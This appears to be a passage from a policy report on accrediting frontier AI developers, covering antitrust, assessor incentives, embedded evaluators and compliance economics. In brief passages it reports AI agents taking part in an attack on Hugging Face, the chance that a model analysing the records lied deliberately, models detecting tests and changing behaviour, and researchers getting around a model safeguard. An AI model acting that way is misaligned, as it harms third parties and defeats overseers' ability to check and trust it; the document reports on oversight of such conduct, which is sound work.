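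Cooperation on standards can turn into illegal collusion, as it did among carmakers in Europe. They worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to clean the exhaust any better than the law required. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* puts the resulting fines at about a billion dollars. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed not to test more thoroughly than the standard required. Roger Alford, a former Justice Department antitrust official, told Clubic that a collective decision to withhold safety measures could amount to illegally fixing quality.

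Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow some conversations about safety between AI developers. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver, since his company had already been talking about safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

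Most of the officials and former officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* think existing law leaves enough room for such collaboration. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they avoided subjects like prices and business plans. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited worried AI developers to come and see him. Developers can also describe a planned collaboration to the department and ask whether it would object.

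The 2014 statement is reasonable advice for sharing information, but it is less help to anyone who wants to make a standard compulsory, because it doesn't deal with refusing to do business with a company that fails a test. The government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but it withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral). A federal law on joint research and standards limits damages for standards bodies that notify the government, but not for the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight considers the law's protection only partial.

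Competitors can lower the risk by writing a standard together but each deciding alone whether to exclude developers that don't meet it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to write a standard and Microsoft decided by itself to host only developers that met it, Microsoft's decision would usually be lawful. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google agreed that none of them would host a developer without accreditation, their agreement would look much more like the boycott of Silver. Their stakes in leading developers would increase the risk, because a smaller company such as Cohere could argue that the platforms were protecting their investments.

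The law thus makes it harder to start the tipping process deliberately. Each gatekeeper would like the others to demand accreditation at the same time, but agreeing to do so is the legally riskiest way to arrange it. Gatekeepers can safely reach the same result only if each decides independently, or if Congress authorises them to act together, as it did for securities dealers in 1938.

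## Whether a compulsory certificate is an honest one

Once gatekeepers demand accreditation, a company needs the certificate whether or not it wants the examination behind it. If the company also chooses and pays its assessor, hiring a lenient one may be the cheapest way to get the certificate.

### Why pressure can reward leniency

When accreditation is optional, most companies that seek it expect to pass. When a gatekeeper requires it, companies that would rather avoid an examination apply too. Suppose one of them would lose $40m a year by refusing accreditation. It could satisfy a strict assessor by spending $20m on improvements, or a lenient one by spending $2m. Either is better than refusing, but because the gatekeeper accepts both certificates, the company can save $18m by choosing the lenient assessor.

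On money alone, an assessor gains by passing a company that should fail when

r·V > d·L

Here *V* is the profit the assessor expects from the client in future years, and *r* is how much a bad report raises the chance of losing that client. The chance that a false pass is discovered is *d*, and *L* is what the assessor would then lose. If the future profit is $3m and a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the assessor $1.5m on average. If a false pass has a 5 percent chance of being discovered and would then cost the assessor $10m, leniency costs it $0.5m on average.

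*L* includes damage to the assessor's reputation. An assessor whose certificates nobody trusted would have nothing to sell, so reputation can keep assessors honest, but only if gatekeepers find out which assessors are lenient and reject their certificates. An insurer has a reason to do so because it pays for accidents. A purchasing manager who mainly wants something to show if a supplier fails can use a lenient certificate just as well as a strict one.

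Credit rating agencies had famous names to protect, but the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, although a housing crash that few people foresaw was partly to blame.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether assessors become more honest when companies no longer choose and pay them. A 1996 court order required Gujarat's more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. The audits were mandatory, so the experiment can't show how private accreditation becomes hard to refuse. But like a company facing a determined gatekeeper, the factories had to have a report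 and could choose who wrote it.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the regulator for two years. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected 233 for a new system. The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
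2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. The auditors didn't know in advance which readings the staff would check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was close to worthless. Its auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but by independent measurements the figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Many audits also sold for less than the required tests cost, so some auditors probably never did the tests.

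Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been reporting what their clients wanted.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower when independent teams measured both groups several months after the second round of audits. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution partly because they went to a regulator that could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off.

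In the inequality, random assignment and central payment bring *r* close to zero, and repeated measurements raise *d*. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how well random assignment would work without the checks. It also concerned a quantity that a second person can measure with the same instrument. An assessor judging whether an AI developer's managers take safety seriously has nothing so simple to measure, so a dishonest judgement would be harder to expose.

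### Rechecking accredited hospitals

Medicare has long checked its accreditors' judgements with validation surveys. State inspectors carry out their own full inspection of a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The Medicare agency then calculates a "disparity rate", the share of sampled hospitals where the inspectors found a serious (condition-level) deficiency that the accreditor had missed.

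GAO's 2004 report, which helped end the Joint Commission's special legal position, used validation surveys of 500 hospitals from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems at 123, or 78 percent. The results were no better in 2014, when inspectors resurveyed 103 general hospitals that private accreditors had just visited. The inspectors found serious deficiencies at 41, and the accreditors had missed them at 39.

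The official disparity rate for 2014 was 38 percent because it divides the 39 missed cases by all 103 hospitals. This makes the accreditors look better at finding serious problems than they were, since they missed 95 percent of the cases the state found.

Accreditors object that a hospital can change a good deal in 60 days. They also argue that two competent inspectors can disagree, and that the disparity rate doesn't count problems that the accreditor found and the state missed. Many of the deficiencies that accreditors missed concerned buildings and fire safety, where inspectors can differ over how serious a faulty door is.

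These are reasonable objections to treating every disparity as an accreditor's mistake. But the first survey also warns the hospital, so one would expect fewer problems at the second visit, unless staff relaxed once the surveyors had left. Sending two state teams to the same hospitals would show how much of the disparity is ordinary disagreement between inspectors. Without that comparison, the surveys show that accreditation is a poor guide to what state inspectors will find, but not that accreditors were protecting paying clients.

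In 2018 Medicare announced a trial of a different check, in which state inspectors watch the accreditor's surveyors at work. This deals with the 60-day gap, but surveyors are likely to be more careful when they know someone is watching.

### When the certificate is real and the practice isn't

Even an honest assessor can approve a company that follows its written procedures only when an audit is due. For *Firm Self-regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed companies in China that held ISO 9000 quality certificates and asked how far each used the standard in its everyday work.

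All the companies had passed, but some had made the standard part of their work while others had done little beyond getting the certificate. Companies followed the standard more thoroughly when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish them for falling short. The companies described their own behaviour, so some probably exaggerated, and customers may have chosen to monitor the suppliers they valued most. Still, the result suggests that when a gatekeeper asks only for a certificate, companies will often do little more than get one.

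### Who evaluates frontier AI

Few organisations can assess a frontier AI developer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. By mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI had named six organisations between them: Accenture, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, SecureBio and Transluce. METR, which was working with both developers, lists fewer than 30 technical staff on its website.

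Nobody has settled how to pay for this work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model.

METR relies on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which puts it about as far from client-paid assessment as a private evaluator can get. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, and it can't do much of its work without that access. *V* can therefore be large even for an evaluator that doesn't charge developers, because a developer can withhold access as easily as a fee.

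### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what an evaluator can do on these terms. Two METR employees, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the conditions:

- METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.
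- OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate, were outside the scope.
- The investigators could ask for data but couldn't take it directly from OpenAI's systems. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms.

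The free credits were necessary because the records were too long for three people to read. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR admits it could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately false.

OpenAI was more helpful than the contract required. It first supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected. The investigators said the set was incomplete, and OpenAI later shared nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Assessors can use this kind of check whenever a company chooses what to show them.

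But METR was also thinking about future invitations. It says in a footnote that the team worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. Few auditors admit such pressure so frankly, and the admission makes the report easier to trust. It also shows that an auditor that refuses a developer's money still has an incentive to stay on good terms with the developer.

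### What the embedded evaluators have agreed

In September Dario Amodei promised that evaluators working inside Anthropic could publish their main findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, from two people familiar with the contract talks, that as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

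Anthropic then gave METR much more freedom than OpenAI had in the summer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

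Only METR has these terms so far. Evaluators at Anthropic's middle level see less but can still publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station in large banks. METR's day-to-day access may well be similar, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

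Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is closer to ordinary client-paid assessment. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees and can offer far more staff than METR, but a harsh report could endanger a partnership worth much more than the assessment.

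OpenAI announced its own agreements on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the settling of disputes. Each assessor has a specific task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
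| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

These terms give the assessors some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. It can also refuse Apollo information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not because the information would look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. However, a company could sometimes give a permitted reason to hide a forbidden one, and Apollo may not be able to tell.

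The engagements are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, although a longer one may follow in early 2027. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That is one of the first things an accreditor would want to know. Staff might be able to tell the assessors, but some may be afraid to after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

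### Four levels of assurance

A reader can't judge an assessment without knowing how much the assessor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The costs they give are their own loose estimates.

| Level | What the assessor can see | Time and cost | What it can conclude | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; the company's written statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | It found no glaring problem in this system | Poor practice behind good documents; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
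| AAL-2 | Some of the internal workings of key systems; logs, decision records and past incidents; staff across the company | Months; $1m or more | The company followed its stated practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; anything else it asks for | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed major training runs and is not hiding serious safety gaps | Tampered monitoring systems; collusion; compromised chips |
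| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records of all computing; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1 an assessor largely takes the company's word for whatever it can't test. At AAL-2 it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and comparing the model it examined with the one customers use. Only the two highest levels are designed to catch a company that sets out to deceive, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues did not think either was feasible. They hoped that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027.

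Independence requirements also get stricter with each level. An AAL-1 assessor only has to disclose its conflicts of interest, while an AAL-2 assessor needs several sources of income and cooling-off periods for staff who move between it and the industry. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the assessed company. METR already meets that condition, though no developer has yet given it AAL-3 access.

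The current arrangements don't exactly match the scheme's levels. OpenAI's pilots use AAL-2 methods, such as on-site work and conversations with staff, but their scope is nearer to AAL-1. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to a full AAL-2 assessment, and might become more than that if it lasts for years.

An assessor with a narrow scope can describe a system accurately but still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an assessor might confirm that a developer's best-known product is well protected while a riskier model runs inside the company with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern, because about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An accurate report on ChatGPT would not have covered that model.

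An AAL-1 report and an AAL-3 report could both lead to an announcement that a developer had "passed an independent assessment". A gatekeeper that wanted to know more would have to specify the level in its contract. Price shouldn't be an obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is trivial for a company with Anthropic's revenue. Developers are more likely to resist giving assessors access, which puts their trade secrets at risk.

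### Remedies for client-paid assessment

Most proposals for making assessors more honest change who chooses them, who pays them or who checks their work. A gatekeeper with enough bargaining power could write most of these changes into its contracts. It would need a law only for developers it can't reach or for powers that a contract can't create.

| Remedy | What private parties could arrange | What needs a law |
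|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A common fund that developers agree to support | A levy that no developer can refuse |
| Assigned assessors | An insurer or large customer picks the assessor | Assignment for every developer |
| Oversight of assessors | A private body withdraws its approval | Fines, and bans that bind the whole market |
| Rechecks | A contract lets a second assessor in | Entry without the developer's consent |
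| Published findings | The developer gives up its right to block them | A duty to publish |

**Pooled fees.** Paying assessors from a pool of developers' fees stops a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with money. But it does little if the developer can still choose the assessor, because the pool then pays whomever the developer prefers. Developers could set up a pool voluntarily, though the most careless would have reason to stay out. Donations like those that fund METR have a similar effect, but they may not be enough to pay for regular assessments of every developer, and donors have their own opinions about AI.

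**Assigned assessors.** Assigning the assessor is more important because it also prevents the developer from replacing a critic. An insurer could hire the assessor itself, as Weil proposes for compulsory insurance, and so could a government purchaser. Random assignment would be difficult now because there are only about six assessors. Some specialise in a single kind of risk and some have commercial ties to a developer, so a draw might have only one or two suitable candidates. Developers would also have to reveal secrets to an organisation they hadn't chosen. A gatekeeper could start by letting each developer reject one or two assessors from a list, and then choose one of the rest itself.

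Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects accounting firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

The PCAOB's record suggests that oversight finds many faults without removing their cause. In its 2024 inspections, it concluded that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed. It picks riskier audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

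A private recognition body could also inspect AI assessors' work, but it could only withdraw its approval. Developers could keep hiring an assessor it had rejected unless gatekeepers objected. The same limit applies to California's list under SB 813. Any overseer would find it hard to police a scheme like AIUC-1, whose owner also sells the insurance.

Rechecks by a second assessor are affordable in an industry with so few companies. Suppose five developers each have a $1m assessment every year, and a second assessor repeats one at random. This adds $1m to the $5m total and gives each assessment a 20 percent chance of being rechecked. The second assessor could rerun tests on the same version of a model and get comparable results. It would have more trouble with judgements about management, where Medicare's experience suggests the two assessors would argue over who was right. A gatekeeper could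 require rechecks by contract, but a developer that cared more about its secrets than about the gatekeeper's business could still refuse, because the second assessor needs the same access as the first.

When an assessor's findings are published, insurers, customers and other experts can see what it checked, so a careless pass is more likely to damage its reputation. A developer will sometimes accept publication when no law requires it, as Anthropic did in its agreement with METR. The law can also block publication, as it does for most hospital accreditation surveys.

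Some information has to stay private, including details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a redacted report while their boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the full version. They also want assessors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already can. A gatekeeper could treat an unexplained redaction the same way.

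## What is different about frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers differ from hospitals, shops and airlines in several ways that weaken the bargaining power of gatekeepers such as buyers, insurers and cloud platforms.

### Six clients instead of thousands

The Joint Commission has thousands of clients, so it loses a negligible share of its fees when it withdraws approval from one hospital. An accreditor whose only clients were six frontier developers would lose about a sixth of its fees if it withdrew approval from one, and might have to dismiss experts it could not easily rehire.

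The small number of frontier developers also makes each one harder to judge. A hospital surveyor can compare one hospital's infection control with that of hundreds of others, but an accreditor with six clients has little basis for knowing which lapses are normal. URAC's board can review a health care company without knowing its name, but any expert would recognise a frontier developer from its file.

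In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) doubts that the roughly five frontier developers need private assessors. Governments use private assessors, as FedRAMP does, when officials can't handle the number of assessments themselves. She argues that government staff could assess so few companies, perhaps sooner, and that the companies would then not be paying their own assessors. She allows that the workload may grow as model versions and internal uses multiply, and that a mix of public and private assessors would then be reasonable.

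Multi-year funding is a fairly good remedy for the loss of fees. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy 2026) proposes that developers commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. An accreditor with a five-year commitment could fail a client in the second year and still receive its $5m in each of the next three. The developer would still decide whether to renew, but it could not punish the accreditor immediately.

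A body with early access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a danger that hospital accreditors don't face. A developer could therefore refuse on security grounds, and it might be right to.

### Customers with no equal substitute

A gatekeeper that turns away an unaccredited developer may have to use a worse model, and its dependence on a developer can grow quickly. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and its own applications, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025. A company that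 has built software on Claude and trained its staff to use it would have a lot to replace if it switched developers.

Yet customers do switch developers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter because its models compared poorly with rivals' for a while. New models and aggressive price cuts helped OpenAI's revenue rise nearly 50 percent in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's own price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters.

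A customer who insists on accreditation therefore gives up little when two leading models are about equal, but a lot when one is months ahead. Unfortunately, the next model from a developer with a clear lead is also the most likely to have dangers that nobody has seen before.

### Danger before the first sale

An AI developer can do harm with a model it has never sold, unlike a hospital, which endangers patients by treating them. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express. In Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus, this kind of work is the core of its business plan. Anthropic wants AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it says it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

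Buyers usually ask for a certificate when they sign a contract, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine training and how the company divides its computing capacity among projects, which could reveal risky work that isn't part of any product.

A buyer could still use a contract for a developer's current model to influence models that have not been released. A bank, for example, could reserve the right to stop using Claude if Anthropic kept an assessor away from its unreleased systems. But the bank would probably give up this clause early in a negotiation, because it gains little from an examination of a model it may never use. A cloud platform is in a better position because it supplies the computing capacity for training and can set conditions before the model exists. Nguyen and colleagues want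 any funding agreement to include access to unreleased systems.

Developers sometimes hold back without pressure from a gatekeeper. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This shows that a developer can withstand a delay before training, but Anthropic made the decision itself and could decide differently next time.

### Models that change faster than the accreditation cycle

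The Joint Commission may go 36 months between surveys of a hospital. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on July 9, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026), and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). At one release every three months, a developer would make 12 releases in 36 months.

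A model can also become riskier without changing, because customers find uses that its testers did not foresee. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A certificate based on those tests could therefore be wrong when it is issued.

Brundage and colleagues would replace the fixed cycle with continuous assessment:

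- Assessors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at intervals.
- A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.
- Automated monitoring would follow things that can change daily, such as how a model responds to requests from customers' software.

Each finding would state the conditions under which it held and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer applied. Nguyen and colleagues similarly want to certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at one point in time. They admit early evaluations would deserve only provisional confidence.

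This answer to the technical problem is convincing but awkward for gatekeepers. A bank can't change its AI supplier every time a finding lapses, so it would need to allow a grace period. Suppose each new release cancels the old finding and the assessor takes 60 days to issue another. If the developer releases a model every 90 days, the bank will be relying on an expired finding two-thirds of the time. Certifying a process also brings back the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, which provides little information about the model itself.

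### Developers beyond the gatekeepers' reach

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are approaching the frontier, and TechCentral notes that Hassabis has not explained how an American standards body would get them to submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, believes that security comes from broad access, and released his latest model openly. An open-weight developer like Zhipu publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Nobody can recall those copies. Khan adds that the developer can't see what people do with the copies, so it can't report accidents.

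A laboratory that sells nothing is also hard to compel. Its revenue, *R* in the earlier compliance formula, is zero, so refusing accreditation costs it only *P*, which here means any better terms investors would offer an accredited laboratory. Its investors and its computing supplier are the only gatekeepers that can put pressure on it.

Accreditation can still put some pressure on foreign developers. A Chinese company that wanted American or European banks as customers would face the same demands as Anthropic, and a bank could refuse to run an unaccredited model even if it was free. Nguyen and colleagues hope that a trusted mark would help American models compete with cheaper foreign ones. But a developer can decline that business and stay in its home market, and a criminal who downloads an open model won't care whether its developer is accredited. If accreditation delays American models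 or makes them more expensive, some customers could switch to developers that avoid it.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, observed that comparable international standards bodies, such as the Financial Action Task Force, worked because countries faced a real penalty for not complying. Private gatekeepers can impose such a penalty only on developers that want to do business with them.

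### Harm to people outside the contract

A bank that buys Claude mainly wants to know whether it will work well for the bank. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and most of the people exposed to those risks have no contract with Anthropic. A customer that would suffer a thousandth of the damage has about a thousandth of the public's reason to pay for prevention. So even a gatekeeper that requires accreditation may choose a standard that covers reliability and data protection but leaves out the worst dangers.

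As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to consider outsiders. According to its registration statement, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct" and its stated public mission. However, Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty, so the people affected cannot.

A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If claims like this succeed, developers and their investors will bear the cost of harm to third parties, which will give them more reason to want an outside assessment. Damages can't do this for a disaster too large for the company to pay for, and insurers can't cover such a loss either.

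### How much revenue would have to depend on accreditation

The compliance formula can show how these features combine. Consider a hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $50bn. It loses 40 cents for each dollar of revenue that disappears, and it could replace half of any business it lost. Gatekeepers have a 50 percent chance of enforcing their demand, and accreditation brings no savings on insurance or capital. Accreditation costs $500m a year, of which $450m comes from delayed releases. The developer complies when

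0.5 · *s* · (1 − 0.5) · 0.4 · $50bn ≥ $500m

The left side is $5bn times *s*, where *s* is the share of revenue that depends on accreditation. The developer therefore complies if at least 10 percent of its revenue, or $5bn, depends on accreditation.

| Case | Expected loss if all revenue depended on accreditation | Yearly cost of accreditation | Share of revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5bn | $500m | 10% |
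| Delay costs four times as much | $5bn | $1.85bn | 37% |
| Customers can switch easily (*q* = 0.9, *a* = 0.2) | $14.4bn | $500m | 3.5% |
| Easy switching and expensive delay | $14.4bn | $1.85bn | 13% |
| The developer can replace most lost business (*a* = 0.9) | $1bn | $500m | 50% |

If customers can switch easily, gatekeepers are more willing to enforce their demand for accreditation. A developer also has more trouble replacing the customers it loses, because other buyers have good alternatives too. But easy switching also means that a developer that delays a release can lose more customers to a rival that releases its model first. The two effects largely cancel out in the table, so fiercer competition would not necessarily make accreditation harder to refuse.

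### How realistic the figures are

The assumed revenue of $50bn is reasonable. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17bn amounts to $68bn a year, which would lower the share needed to about 7 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

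*Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue. If all of that spending served customers and stopped when they left, *m*, the share of a departing customer's revenue that is lost as margin, would be about 0.4. But some of the spending pays for training, and Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not customers use it, so *m* could be considerably higher. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109 percent, but that includes its research costs and doesn't show what it would lose with each departing customer.

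**The proportion of lost business Anthropic could replace**, *a*, is one of the least certain figures. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could give a departing customer's capacity to someone else. For now, *a* may be well above 0.5, which would push the share needed towards the 50 percent in the table's last row. It could fall as new capacity arrives, because Anthropic will need many more customers to pay for the roughly half of its $895bn in commitments that falls due before December 2030.

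**Enforcement.** No gatekeeper is known to have demanded accreditation from a frontier developer, so nobody knows what *q* would be, and *s* is currently zero or close to it.

Nearly all of the cost of accreditation would come from delay, such as Hassabis's proposed review of up to 30 days. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4bn between the second and third quarters, so its monthly revenue was growing by about $0.6bn each month. If a review set that growth back by a month and Anthropic caught up a month later, it would lose $0.6bn in revenue, or $240m at a 40% margin. Two such delays a year would cost nearly $500m, or about four times that if catching up took four months each time. If assessors worked alongside the company's own testers before release, there might be almost no delay.

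A developer that complies may still have a choice. In the starting case, refusal costs $500m a year, which Anthropic could easily pay from its reserves. OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter, would find that cost harder to ignore.

### Whether two or three gatekeepers would be enough

Only a few customers may need to insist on a certificate. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none accounted for more than 10 percent. Sacra, a research firm, puts the five customers' share at 21 percent in the third quarter. The two customers said to bring in a fifth of revenue between them have therefore probably become less important. Customers that spend at least $100,000 a year account for 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The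 rest comes from about 40 million smaller customers, who are unlikely to ask for a certificate.

OpenAI probably depends more on individuals, since about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, said business customers now bring in most of its revenue but gave no exact split.

Cloud platforms could put more pressure on a developer than any single customer could. Sales through the marketplaces of cloud providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. If these three platforms split those sales equally, each would account for 16 percent of revenue. With the other assumptions unchanged, a demand for accreditation from one of them would expose the hypothetical developer to an expected loss of $800m, more than the $500m cost of accreditation. On these figures, one large platform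 might be enough to give an AI accreditor the kind of leverage that Medicare gave the Joint Commission.

But a marketplace is only one way to buy Claude. If nine in ten of those customers could buy directly from Anthropic instead, a demand from all three platforms would put only $480m at risk. The platforms could make a stronger threat by using their control over computing capacity. They would still have to act separately to avoid breaking antitrust law, and those that own shares in Anthropic have reason to avoid a public quarrel with it.

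The June shutdown suggests that a platform like Amazon has the skill to find problems in a frontier model, although the penalty came from the government. TechCentral reports that Amazon's researchers had got around a safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. By Anthropic's account, they did it simply by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but the government imposed the export controls that took the model offline worldwide.

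That episode also gives developers a selfish reason to want accreditation. Anthropic complained that it had no rules or procedure to follow when it negotiated the model's return. If accreditation cut the yearly chance of a $2bn shutdown by 10 percentage points, it would be worth $200m a year to the developer, and the share of revenue needed in the starting case would fall from 10 to 6 percent. But TechCentral cautions that a determined administration could still act outside any agreed procedure.

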